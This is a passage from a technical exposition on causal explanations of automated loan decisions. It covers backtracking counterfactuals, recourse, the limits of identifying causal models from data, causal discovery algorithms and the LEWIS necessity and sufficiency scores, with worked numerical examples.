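Karimi anticipates this objection and denies that his result is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem, which researchers almost never have but try to approach. The comparison only partly works, because the Bayes optimal classifier is best by an independent standard, its error rate, while in Karimi's argument the true model is itself the standard. His reply gives a reason to adopt the definition in the second step, but the theorem is still not independent evidence for it.

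The fourth step carries the rest of the weight, and Karimi presents it as an assumption. He defends it for models that fit the same observations but disagree about the direction of an arrow, because an intervention could tell them apart. It is less secure for models with the same diagram. In the savings equation, for example, one could replace the background factor with its negative and subtract it instead of adding it:

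savings = 0.3 × income − new background factor.

This is a different equation, with a different distribution for the background factor unless the original distribution was symmetric, but it gives the same answer to every question about income, savings and loans. The two models' answers to the six questions differ only if one of the questions asks for the background factors themselves. Karimi's question about the "underlying factors" behind the data might be read that way, but few applicants would ask it.

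Even if every step holds, the theorem shows only that a wrong model gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions, which may not be the one somebody asked. Suppose an analyst believes people save half of any extra income, when they actually save 30 per cent. She will be wrong about the income the first applicant would have needed, but she will still be right that savings of 12.5 would have secured approval at an income of 20, because savings affect no other input.

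The question about a different input is also ambiguous, because "a different input" can mean a different entry on the form or a different life for the applicant. Anyone who can run the model can answer the question in the first sense. In his proof, Karimi lists hidden confounding and reverse causation as obstacles to finding out how a model turns inputs into outputs, but they hinder only someone who has records of inputs and outputs and cannot run the model. He could reply that the program is itself a causal model, and he does describe a neural network as one, with its layers and outputs as the variables and the properties of the input as background factors. But in that case, the lender already has the necessary causal model.

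Sufficiency needs a similar qualification, because a model can meet Karimi's definition of a complete answer without explaining anything to the person who asked. He writes that even a perfect causal model of the pixels in an image would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they use, and that there is no single correct way to divide the world into variables.

His practical advice is more modest than his theorems. He accepts that correlation-based methods may be enough to spot patterns or biases when no one plans to intervene, and that how much causal knowledge a person needs depends on what they want to do. He also admits that finding the causal model may be as hard as explaining the system without it. The loan examples support this weaker position, because an applicant who asks about her own finances needs an answer based on at least part of a causal model of the world,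 while a clerk checking a form does not.

### A changed cause or a changed past

Even when the developer has chosen a question about the applicant's finances and knows all the equations, "if her savings had been 8 instead of 5" can mean two things. It can describe an intervention, in which the extra money appears and everything before it stays the same. It can also describe a different past, in which all the usual equations hold but her circumstances differ in a way that leaves her with savings of 8. Philosophers call the second a *backtracking* counterfactual because we reason backwards from the savings to their causes.

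In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) give what they believe is the first general method for computing backtracking counterfactuals in a structural causal model. They use a firing squad to illustrate how these differ from interventional counterfactuals. A court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot. Under an intervention, such as his rifle jamming, the court has still given its order, so the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, the first rifleman could have held his fire only if the captain had not signalled, which would have happened only if the court had given no order, so the second rifleman does not shoot either and the prisoner lives.

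In the loan example, the applicant's actual income is 20 and her background factor is −1. An intervention gives one answer, while backtracking gives several.

| How savings come to be 8 | Income | Background factor | Lender's total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on savings | 20 | −1, but no longer affects savings | 36 | refuse |
| Backtracking, different background factor | 20 | 2 | 36 | refuse |
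| Backtracking, some of each | 25 | 0.5 | 41 | refuse |
| Backtracking, different income | 30 | −1 | 46 | approve |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution to the model to choose between the possible pasts. For each actual setting of the background factors, it gives the probability of every alternative setting, usually with higher probabilities for settings closer to the actual one. If the alternatives for income and for the background factor follow independent bell curves centred on the applicant's actual values, with standard deviations of 10 for income and 3 for the background factor, the third row of the table is the most probable past. The probability that the lender would have approved her is then about 29 per cent, compared with zero under an intervention. If the standard deviation for income is 5 instead, the probability drops from 29 to about 6 per cent.

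Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat this distribution as a design choice. The developer of a backtracking system can therefore change its answers without changing the equations or the data. The developer would have to justify that choice to anyone who disputed an explanation.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues see interventions as right for recourse, because someone who acts on advice intervenes. They think backtracking may be better for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. For these purposes, they suggest starting from the foil and asking what would most probably have been different if the lender had approved the applicant. With standard deviations of 10 and 3, the answer is an income of about 28.2 and savings of about 8.4. These values reasonably describe how she differs from a successful applicant, but they would be bad advice. If she had raised only her income, to 28.2,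 her savings would have risen to about 7.5 and the lender would still have refused her.

Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge in one respect, because its answers depend on how the background factors determine the other variables but not on how those variables affect one another. Suppose that two quantities are always equal because both match a single background factor. The first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or the factor might cause both directly. All three models give the same backtracking counterfactuals, so a developer doesn't need to know which is correct. For the same reason, the answers cannot show whether changing one quantity would change the other, which is what someone looking for a cause wants to know. Some questions also have no backtracking answer. For example, no value of the background factor would make these two quantities differ, whereas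 an intervention could.

Psychological research suggests that people use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others (2013), in which participants were more likely to backtrack when explicitly directed to the causes of the imagined change, but mostly did not when asked directly about its effects. "Would the lender have approved me if my savings had been 8?" is a question about an effect, so most applicants would probably expect the answer for an intervention. LEWIS and the home-seeker method use interventions. The method of Wachter and colleagues follows neither reading, since it leaves the causes and effects of the changed attribute unchanged.

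### Explanations that people can act on

An answer based on the right intervention can still mislead someone who acts on it. In Beckers's version of the home-seeker example, the refused applicant would have needed an income of just over 100,000 if her savings could not change, but just over 85,000 if they rose with her income. If she hears the lower figure, she might conclude that her savings don't matter and spend some of them. She could then reach that income and still not get the loan.

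Beckers therefore argues that an explanation should also specify which variables have to keep their actual values and which ones no one should interfere with. For this applicant, a complete explanation would be that an income of just over 85,000 would have secured the loan, given her initial deposit of 2,500, provided that her savings still depended on her income in the usual way. Keeping a variable at its value is different from leaving it alone. If she left her savings alone, they would grow as her income rose, so to keep them at 25,000 she would have to intervene, for example by spending the extra money. Verma and colleagues do not make this distinction when they suggest that explanations should specify what must not change.

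A statement that certain conditions guarantee a loan needs the same care. Suppose a prospective applicant has an income of 50,000 and made an initial deposit of 25,000. Her savings are 40,000, which is enough for approval. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she might spend 20,000 of her savings and then be refused. Beckers calls this kind of guarantee *weakly sufficient*, because it holds only if no one interferes with anything else. Savings of 45,001 are *directly sufficient*, because they guarantee approval whatever the applicant's income is. He proposes an intermediate kind, *strong sufficiency*, which specifies the variables that people must leave alone. He classifies the sufficiency that Galhotra and colleagues use as a probabilistic version of the weak kind, so a favourable statement from LEWIS could mislead an applicant in the same way.

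People sometimes want to know what an attribute contributed even when changing it alone would not have altered the outcome. Beckers imagines an applicant with an income of 250,000, an initial deposit of 50,000 and savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved her at any income, so lowering her income alone would not change the decision. But an income of 250,000 guarantees approval even if she spends all her savings, while an income of 200,000 does not. That matters if she is thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending her savings before she applies.

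Beckers builds his definition of actual causation around such cases. A value is an actual cause, compared with an alternative value, if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no superfluous parts and the alternative could not have taken its place in an explanation at least as simple. The second condition excludes some absurd advice, such as lighting fires to protect an office. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the sprinklers put it out and the building survives. The fire sets off the sprinklers, so it guarantees the building's survival as long as they work. But without a fire, the building would have survived whether or not the sprinklers worked, which is a simpler explanation. The fire is therefore not a cause of the building's survival.

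Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, the different kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are the different readings of a counterfactual. Developers who treat inputs as independent therefore never have to choose a kind or a reading, which may be why most methods don't offer the choice.

*Robot Pouring* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of actual causation to a robot that spills what it pours. The researchers chose the variables, drew the causal diagram and estimated the probabilities with neural networks, then used the resulting explanations to select different settings for the robot's movements. Developers can test an explanation by having the robot pour again with new settings, but a lender can't test one by rerunning an applicant's past. Beckers's definitions also assume that the explainer knows the whole causal model and that the model is deterministic.

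## What data cannot settle about the causal model

In the loan examples so far, the causal diagram of the applicant's finances and its equations were given. In practice, the developer has past records, perhaps a few experiments, and expert opinion. These can often settle part of the diagram, but they rarely determine the equations well enough to answer every question about individual cases.

### Diagrams that fit the same records

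Suppose a lender's records show that people who earn more also have more savings. Income may affect savings, or savings may affect income, for instance because people with money in the bank can hold out for a better job. Either causal model can produce the same records.

A third variable doesn't always help. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives two models of three yes/no variables that produce identical data. The variables could be good health, steady work and freedom from debt. In the first model, health affects work and work affects debt. In the second, debt affects work and work affects health. Suppose each link has exceptions, so that 10 per cent of people have either good health or steady work but not both, and 10 per cent have either steady work or freedom from debt but not both. Each combination of the three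 is then as common in one model as in the other.

The models give different results for a health programme that makes everyone healthy. Under the first, 82 per cent of people would be free of debt (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Under the second, the figure would stay at 50 per cent, because health affects neither of the other variables.

Analysts can rule out some diagrams by checking which variables are still related among people who have the same value of another variable. Suppose income and inheritance are unrelated in the population but both affect savings. Among people with equal savings, those with lower incomes will then tend to have larger inheritances. This pattern shows that both arrows point towards savings. The two health models don't produce such a pattern. In both, if we already know whether someone has steady work, their health doesn't help to predict their debts. The same is true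 of a third diagram, in which work affects both health and debt. Observational data therefore usually leave a set of diagrams that all fit.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows how large that set can be. One of its constructions works like the wiring of a house with a mains switch, ten fuses and ten appliances. Each appliance runs only if the mains is on and every fuse on its circuit is intact. Any fuse may protect any appliance, so there are 100 possible connections and 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings. Someone who only watches the mains go on and off sees either everything running or nothing running. If all wirings are equally probable, their chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, however long they watch. Ten experiments are enough to identify the wiring if each fuse is removed in turn.

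Few real systems have variables that always change together like this. Much less information is missing if every combination of values sometimes occurs, there is no hidden confounding, and every independence in the data comes from the diagram rather than coincidence. In the worst case, the missing information then grows with the number of variables multiplied by its logarithm, rather than with the square of that number.

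### Causes that nobody recorded

Hidden confounding can also make a drug that lowers survival appear to raise it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if every patient took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, and if none did, 40 per cent would. The drug helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms the rest. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so most patients who take it are resistant.

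If the records include blood pressure, an analyst with the right diagram can compare patients with the same reading, weight the results by how common each reading is, and get the correct 25 and 40 per cent. Without those readings, the analyst has only the misleading 74 and 32 per cent.

An unrecorded cause can also conceal an effect. Suppose half the people in a town take a budgeting course, and half of each group, takers and non-takers, save enough to qualify for a loan. The course would look useless even if a quarter of the town would save enough only with the course, as long as none of these people took it. In that case, if everyone took the course, the share who saved enough would rise from a half to three quarters. Bareinboim and colleagues give equations for a medical treatment with the same numbers.

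They also prove that every causal model has a rival that fits the same observations perfectly but implies a different answer to some question about interventions. When the variables are related, the rival can be a model in which none of them affects any other and a single unobserved factor produces all the relationships among them. In the loan example, that factor might be parents' wealth. A pay rise would then leave the applicant's savings at 5, and she would have needed an income of 35 instead of 29.375.

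Observational data can therefore support causal conclusions only together with assumptions. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), such data are enough to learn the whole model if there is no hidden confounding, the equations are linear, and the background factors are not normally distributed. Without the assumption of no hidden confounding, the data alone never determine a model.

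Emadi's results show that the data and the diagram together determine the effects of all interventions if there is no hidden confounding and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If variables share hidden causes, the amount of missing information can grow in proportion to the number of variables, even when the analyst has the diagram.

### What experts and experiments can add

A diagram usually comes from someone who knows the subject. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, a follow-up to the home-seeker paper, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) present methods that start from such a diagram, which they think experts can draw for many applications.

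In a causal diagram, leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. An arrow from income to savings means only that income may affect savings, and the data can show that the effect is small. Leaving out the arrow from savings to income assumes that a windfall would not change what the applicant earns, which would be wrong for someone who used the money to retrain. Experts can justify many missing arrows by the order of events, since a person's income cannot affect their date of birth. Others are a matter of judgement, and the two FairMind diagrams for the same census records led to opposite conclusions about discrimination.

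Experiments can replace some of this judgement. When researchers assign an attribute at random, its usual causes, including the hidden ones, no longer influence it, so any later difference between the groups is an effect of the attribute. Researchers could randomly assign places on a budgeting course, but not people's incomes over ten years, let alone their race.

Experiments are much easier on a computer program. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers in 26 per cent of cases. More pictures of the original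 kind would not have revealed this, because they never included the combinations that separate shape from colour. A lender's records may have similar gaps, such as a lack of people with high incomes and no savings.

Even someone who can experiment freely needs an assumption about which causal models are possible. To find out what each network relied on, Khanzadeh and colleagues drew up a set of candidate models and looked for an edit on which the candidates disagreed. They made the edit, discarded the candidates that had predicted the wrong result, and repeated this until the remaining candidates predicted the same result for every edit within a set limit. This took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining ones are certain to be right about every edit within the limit. But when a network bypassed a component that all the candidates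 relied on, this guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty more random edits exposed 69 per cent of these failures.

### How well algorithms find diagrams

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the diagram from data. Some test which variables are independent of one another, as in the inheritance example. Others assume that the equations or background factors have a certain form. The newest are neural networks trained on many simulated causal models.

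Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested all these approaches under the same conditions in *CausalArena*. They wrote 1,200 causal models with known diagrams, of which 1,000 were synthetic, 100 imitated real operational processes and 100 used scientific formulas. They also included public tables of real data with published diagrams. They scored each algorithm on how many of the correct arrows it found and how many changes its diagram needed to match the correct one.

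No algorithm performed best in every test. An algorithm that did well on one family of models could be mediocre on another, and those that did well on synthetic models did not reliably do well on real tabular data. More data and additional experiments helped some algorithms much more than others.

One reason for the poor transfer is that simulated data can contain accidental clues. In many simulations, variables further down the causal chain have higher variance, so an algorithm can find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance. This fails on a lender's records, where entering incomes in pence instead of pounds increases their variance without changing the causal order. Li and colleagues also warn that a pre-trained network may score well because the test resembles its training data, so they have held back half of their models from the first public release.

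Tests on real data are harder to arrange because researchers seldom know the true diagram. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) calls the scarcity of known diagrams a fundamental challenge for the field. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the standard test cases. Those with real or controlled data cover protein signalling (11 variables and 17 arrows), gene regulation, and laboratory devices built for the purpose. The test case closest to lending is a 27-variable car insurance network with synthetic data.

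*FoundCause* (2026) presents a pre-trained network designed to handle hidden confounding, and tests it on 14 real and semi-synthetic systems with up to 46 variables. One is a tunnel of lamps, polarising filters and light sensors, whose causal diagram follows from the physics. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but nobody can derive a causal diagram of household finances from physics. When a published diagram rests on expert opinion, a high score shows only that the algorithm's diagram matches the experts' diagram.

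Language models can also propose a diagram from descriptions of the variables, without any data. *CauScientist* (2026) compares diagrams that two Qwen3 models proposed in this way with the results of discovery algorithms. It uses four standard networks of 5 to 37 variables and simulates the data from them. Two of these networks date from the 1980s, so descriptions of them may well be in a language model's training data. A correct diagram could therefore come from memory, so it would be weak evidence that the model could draw a correct one for a particular bank's customers.

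On this evidence, a developer could use an algorithm or a language model to suggest arrows an expert had overlooked, but would still have to justify the diagram on other grounds.

### One experiment and two opposite answers

Suppose researchers run a perfect experiment on the budgeting course. They randomly assign as many people as they like to take the course or not, everyone complies, and they record who later saves enough to qualify for a loan. Exactly half of each group does.

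At least two models can explain this result. In the first, the course makes no difference to anyone. Half of all people save enough whether or not they take it, and the other half never do. In the second, the course reverses the outcome for everyone. Half of all people save enough only if they take the course, and the other half only if they don't. The background factor determines which kind of person someone is, with equal probability.

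| Background factor | Share of people | First model, without course | First model, with course | Second model, without course | Second model, with course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | half | enough | enough | too little | enough |
| Tails | half | too little | too little | enough | too little |

In every column, half of the people save enough, so no experiment on the course can distinguish the two models. Observational data can't either if people's choice to attend doesn't depend on their background factor.

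The two models give different probabilities that someone who attended the course and saved too little would have saved enough if she had not attended. In both, her outcome implies that her coin came up tails. In the first model, she would have saved too little anyway, so the probability is 0. In the second, the course caused her to save too little, so the probability is 1. Bareinboim and colleagues adapt the same pair of models from Pearl for a patient who died after a treatment. The treatment had nothing to do with the death in one model and caused it in the other.

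Mixtures of the two models also fit the experiment. Four kinds of people are possible: those who always save enough, those who never do, those the course helps, and those it harms. The two groups had equal success rates, so the course helps and harms equal shares of people, each written *h*. Of those who took the course, half failed, including the share *h* who failed because of it. The probability that someone who took the course and failed would have succeeded without it is therefore *h* ÷ ½, or 2*h*. Since *h* can be anything from 0 to ½, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

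### Two models with the same diagram

The two coin models have different diagrams, because only the second needs an arrow from the course to savings. But even a correct diagram does not settle the question in general. Karimi and colleagues show this with an example, adapted from a textbook, of two models that have the same diagram and agree on all observations and all experiments.

The models have three variables. A fair coin toss sets the first to 0 or 1. If the first is 0, the second is also 0. If the first is 1, another fair coin toss sets the second to 0 or 1. The third depends on the other two and on a background factor *U*, which takes each whole number from 0 to *K* with equal probability.

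- If the first two variables differ, the third copies the second when *U* is 0 and copies the first when *U* is anything else. This rule is the same in both models.
- If the first two variables are equal, the third is *U* in model A and *K* − *U* in model B.

The models differ only in the last rule. When *U* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *K*, so is *K* − *U*. For any given values of the first two variables, the third therefore has the same distribution in both models. This is true whether those values arose naturally or an experimenter set them, so no amount of observational or experimental data can show which model is correct.

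Suppose the three variables have the values (1, 0, 0), and we want to know what they would have been if the first had been 0. We can compute the answer in each model by abduction, action and prediction.

1. The first two variables differ and the third is 0, so it must have copied the second. That happens only when *U* is 0.
2. Set the first variable to 0.
3. The second variable is now 0 as well. The first two are equal, so the third is *U* in model A, which is 0, and *K* − *U* in model B, which is *K*.

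Model A gives (0, 0, 0) and model B gives (0, 0, *K*). If a lender approved applications when the third variable was at least half of *K*, the applicant would have been refused in one model and approved in the other. Since *K* can be any number, the two answers can be arbitrarily far apart.

Karimi and colleagues derive their Proposition 2, on recourse, from this example. In general, no one can guarantee that an action will succeed without knowing the true structural equations, however much data they have and whatever its type. The exception is an action on attributes that do not affect other variables in the model. The lender can therefore promise the loan applicant approval if she raises her savings to 12.5, but it cannot promise approval at an income of 29.375 unless it knows how her savings will respond.

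A lender can sometimes make up for not knowing the equations by recommending a change large enough to work under any plausible one. With an income of 45, the applicant would get the loan whatever happened to her savings, as long as they didn't fall below zero. But the lender would then be asking her for 25 more in income, when 9.375 more would probably be enough.

Even someone who knows which model is true can sometimes give only probabilities for a counterfactual. Suppose the three variables had been (1, 0, 1), so that *U* could be any number from 1 to *K*. If the first variable had instead been 0, the third would have been somewhere from 1 to *K* in model A, or from 0 to *K* − 1 in model B.

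### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are typical. For a given causal model, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one if every model with the same observed variables and the same answers to all lower-level questions also has the same answers to all higher-level ones. If the top level collapsed to the middle one, experiments could answer every question about what would have happened in a particular case. The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

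Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a dartboard has no area, so a perfectly sharp dart thrown at random has a probability of 0 of landing on it, even though the line exists. To apply this idea to causal models, Bareinboim and colleagues group together models that agree on every question, and represent each group as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. If a model is picked at random from any smooth distribution over this space, the probability that its levels collapse is 0. This is what "almost never" means in the informal version of the theorem. The theorem covers models with no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many values.

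The "almost" applies only to the step from experiments to individual cases. Observations alone never settle all questions about interventions, because of the rival models with hidden causes. For individual cases, the proof takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability, without changing the result of any experiment. Nearly every model allows such a swap.

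The exceptions can still matter in practice. If everyone who took the budgeting course saved enough, and no one would have done so without it, then the course helps everybody, and two models cannot differ on whom it helps. Similarly, a lender's own program always gives the same output for the same complete set of inputs, so anyone who can run it on enough inputs can learn all its outputs. Such deterministic models have measure zero among all causal models, but engineers build them routinely. The theorem is therefore a much greater obstacle to explaining the applicant's finances than to explaining the program.

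It also does not show how far the rival models disagree. In the coin example, their answers differ as much as possible. But in another example, Bareinboim and colleagues alter the drug model without changing the results of any observation or experiment, and the probability of one counterfactual event changes by only half a percentage point.

Using broader variables, such as "financial position" in place of income and savings, does not avoid the problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models whose variables summarise those of a more detailed model.

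### More data does not help

These results would hold even with unlimited data. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) distinguish such results from a shortage of data in *Computational Identifiability*. Under the usual definition of an identifiable question, the distribution of the observed variables is known exactly, as if the lender had infinitely many records. In the coin example, the researchers know that exactly half of each group save enough, but the answer could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

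*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses three versions of Shapley values, one for each level of the hierarchy, to explain how a program classifies coloured digits. One figure shows all three with error bars. For the two lower levels, the bars show estimation error, which would shrink with more data. For the top level, they show the range of answers that the experimental data allow, and that range would remain however many pictures the researchers used.

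Bynum and colleagues propose a more practical definition of an answerable question for people with limited data. The analyst states how probable different causal models are, then has a computer search for a formula that usually comes close to the right answer on datasets of the size available. A question might then count as answerable even though a few improbable models would give a different answer, or as unanswerable because there are only 50 records. The result depends on the probabilities the analyst chose, so someone who disputes an explanation could dispute those too.

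### How much is missing

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that information is missing but not how much. Emadi measures the gap in bits, the number of yes/no facts one would have to add to the lower-level answers to get the higher-level ones.

If we know that one of the two models is correct, the coin example is missing one bit. Ten separate courses, each with its own outcome, would be missing ten bits, because each course could follow either model, giving 1,024 combinations. One of Emadi's constructions has 20 variables and likewise allows 1,024 possible sets of counterfactual answers. In another, the answers depend on hidden combinations of variables, and 20 variables can leave 100 bits missing. In both constructions, the bits are missing even though the analyst knows the exact result of every experiment that sets any group of variables to fixed values.

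Emadi designed these families of models to be hard, so the figures do not describe ordinary loan records. He also proves that the missing information grows at most slightly faster than the number of variables if each variable has only a few direct causes, and the equations and the distributions of the background factors come from a short fixed list. A diagram with few arrows would therefore limit how much a developer has to assume only if the developer also had good reason to restrict the equations to such a list.

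### Which questions can still have answers

Under the theorem, lower-level data cannot settle every higher-level question, but they may settle some. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. A diagram contains knowledge about interventions, so it can be used with records to estimate a drug's effect. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) developed procedures that decide whether a diagram makes a given question identifiable, including questions about individual cases. The procedures are complete, so if they fail to find a formula, the diagram and data do not determine the answer.

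Further assumptions can make more questions identifiable. Suppose the researchers in the coin example assume monotonicity, which here means that the course never harms anyone's savings. Then *h* is 0, and someone who attended and saved too little would certainly have saved too little without the course. Under weaker assumptions, the data may still limit the answer to a range narrower than 0 to 1. An assumption about the form of the equations may even allow an answer for one particular person.

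However, Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test can verify any assumption strong enough to give counterfactual probabilities from experimental results in general. This is true even when the analyst knows the order in which the variables occur. It also applies to the two probabilities LEWIS reports: the probability that an approved applicant would have been refused without a certain attribute, and the probability that a refused applicant would have been approved with it.

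Data can sometimes refute such an assumption. If fewer people saved enough with the course than without it, the course must have harmed some of them, and monotonicity would be false. But if the two groups do equally well, the course may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed half the people who took it. A researcher who prefers the first explanation has to justify it using knowledge of how budgeting courses work.

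## Scores from a causal diagram and past decisions

In the first example, the auditor needed the equations to work out that a refused applicant would have had a two-thirds probability of approval at an income of 30. LEWIS can compute the same figure from approval rates. The lender approves a quarter of applicants with an income of 20 and three quarters of those with an income of 30. Suppose that income is unrelated to the background factor and that monotonicity holds, so a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Then the difference between the two rates, one half, is the share of all applicants whom the lender would refuse at 20 but approve at 30. Since the lender refuses three quarters of applicants at 20, the share of those refused who would have been approved at 30 is ½ ÷ ¾, or two thirds.

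Monotonicity allows LEWIS to replace the structural equations with past decisions and a causal diagram.

### Three scores

LEWIS needs a record of the model's inputs and decisions, a causal diagram of the attributes, and an order for each attribute's values from less to more favourable. It sorts continuous attributes such as income into bands. If the values have no obvious order, as with the purpose of a loan, LEWIS infers one by comparing the model's decisions for each value. An inferred order shows which values get more favourable decisions on average. This is weaker than monotonicity, because a value that helps most applicants may still harm a few.

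LEWIS computes three scores for a pair of values, such as a good and a poor credit history.

- The *necessity score* covers applicants with a good history whom the lender approved. It is the probability that the lender would have refused them if their history had been poor.
- The *sufficiency score* covers applicants with a poor history whom the lender refused. It is the probability that the lender would have approved them if their history had been good.
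- The *combined score* covers all applicants. It is the probability that the lender would approve someone with a good history and refuse the same person with a poor one.

In symbols, *x* is the good history, *x′* the poor one, *o* approval, *o′* refusal and *k* whatever else is known about the applicants:

necessity = Pr(*o′* had *X* been *x′* | *x*, *o*, *k*)

sufficiency = Pr(*o* had *X* been *x* | *x′*, *o′*, *k*)

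combined = Pr(*o* had *X* been *x*, and *o′* had *X* been *x′* | *k*)

Maeve's 28 per cent for the purpose of her loan is a sufficiency score, because the model rejected her application. Irrfan, another applicant in the same example, got his loan and has a necessity score of 53 per cent for credit history, which means he would have had a 53 per cent probability of refusal with a worse history.

The context *k* determines whom a score describes. A *global* score has an empty context and describes everyone. A *contextual* score has a context of a few attributes, such as being male. A *local* score is meant to explain the decision about one person, so its context contains all of that person's attributes. When an attribute has more than two values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so an attribute with many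 values may look more important than it is, especially in a small dataset.

### Good and poor credit histories

Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants with a good credit history and 30 per cent of those with a poor one, and nothing affects both credit history and the decision. The four kinds of people in the budgeting course example are possible here too. A model could approve some applicants only if their history were poor, for example because it treats a long record of repaid loans as a sign that someone borrows too often.

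Let *d* be the share of applicants whom the lender would approve only with a poor history. Applicants approved either way are counted in both the 80 per cent and the 30 per cent; the rest of the 80 per cent are approved only with a good history, and the rest of the 30 per cent only with a poor one. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the applicants counted in both, so the share approved only with a good history is 0.5 + *d*. The share refused either way is 0.2 − *d*, which cannot be negative, so *d* is at most 0.2.

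| Kind of applicant | Share if *d* is 0 | Share if *d* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 30% | 10% |
| Approved only with a good history | 50% | 70% |
| Approved only with a poor history | 0% | 20% |
| Refused either way | 20% | 0% |

All three scores depend on the share in the second row, which is itself the combined score. We get the necessity score by dividing that share by the 80 per cent whom the lender approves with a good history, and the sufficiency score by dividing it by the 70 per cent whom the lender refuses with a poor one.

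| Score | Calculation | With monotonicity (*d* = 0) | Without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | (0.5 + *d*) ÷ 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Sufficiency | (0.5 + *d*) ÷ 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.714 to 1 |
| Combined | 0.5 + *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that no one can narrow such ranges without further assumptions. They also proved that the value under monotonicity is always the lowest in the range. LEWIS's scores are therefore too low if monotonicity is false but the rest of the calculation is right. A sufficiency score that is too low does little harm to an applicant who acts on it, because the chance of approval is higher than the score indicates. But if the necessity score is too low, an investigator who wants to know how many approved men got their loans because they were men could miss a good deal of discrimination.

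Using a rule of thumb based on the same arithmetic, courts have sometimes held that a chemical more probably than not caused a particular exposed person's illness if exposure more than doubles the risk of the disease. Without confounding, the necessity score is at least 1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, which exceeds a half when the risk more than doubles. Tian and Pearl point out that the rule is conservative, because the true probability may be higher than this minimum.

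### When age affects both

Older applicants have had more time to build up a good credit history, and the lender may also favour them for other reasons. Suppose two thirds of the applicants with a good history are 40 or over, compared with one third of those with a poor one, and the lender approves these shares:

| Age | Good history | Poor history |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 20% |
| 40 or over | 90% | 50% |

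The overall approval rates are still 80 and 30 per cent. Part of the gap between them is now due to age, so LEWIS has to compare people of the same age. Galhotra and colleagues prove that under monotonicity, the necessity score is

[Σ*c* Pr(*o′* | *c*, *x′*, *k*) × Pr(*c* | *x*, *k*) − Pr(*o′* | *x*, *k*)] ÷ Pr(*o* | *x*, *k*),

where *c* stands for the attributes that need adjustment, here the age group. The sum is the refusal rate that people with good histories would have had with poor ones. The lender refuses 80 per cent of the younger applicants with poor histories and 50 per cent of the older ones. Weighting these by the ages of the people with good histories gives ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 50, or 60 per cent. The lender actually refuses 20 per cent of them, so 40 per cent owe their approval to their history. They are half of the 80 per cent who got a loan, and the necessity score is 0.5 instead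 of 0.625. By similar calculations, the sufficiency score falls from 0.714 to 0.571 and the combined score from 0.5 to 0.4.

The causal diagram shows which attributes to adjust for. These attributes must account for every common cause of credit history and the decision, and must not include anything that credit history affects. If a good history gives people cheaper credit and therefore smaller debts, comparing only people with equal debts would remove part of the effect the score is meant to measure.

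### Combining records with experiments

Tian and Pearl also derived ranges that hold even if monotonicity fails or there is hidden confounding. They divide people into eight groups, by whether a person has the attribute and which of the four kinds the person belongs to. Records and experiments each fix the combined size of certain sets of these groups. *Linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, then finds the lowest and highest scores that fit all the totals.

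Let *A* be the actual approval rate, and let *A*₁ and *A*₀ be the rates if everyone had a good history and if no one did. *A*₁ and *A*₀ can be estimated from an experiment, or by adjusting for recorded common causes if there are no hidden ones. Each score lies in the range given below, limited to values from 0 to 1.

| Score | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | (*A* − *A*₀) ÷ share good and approved | (1 − *A*₀ − share poor and refused) ÷ share good and approved |
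| Sufficiency | (*A*₁ − *A*) ÷ share poor and refused | (*A*₁ − share good and approved) ÷ share poor and refused |
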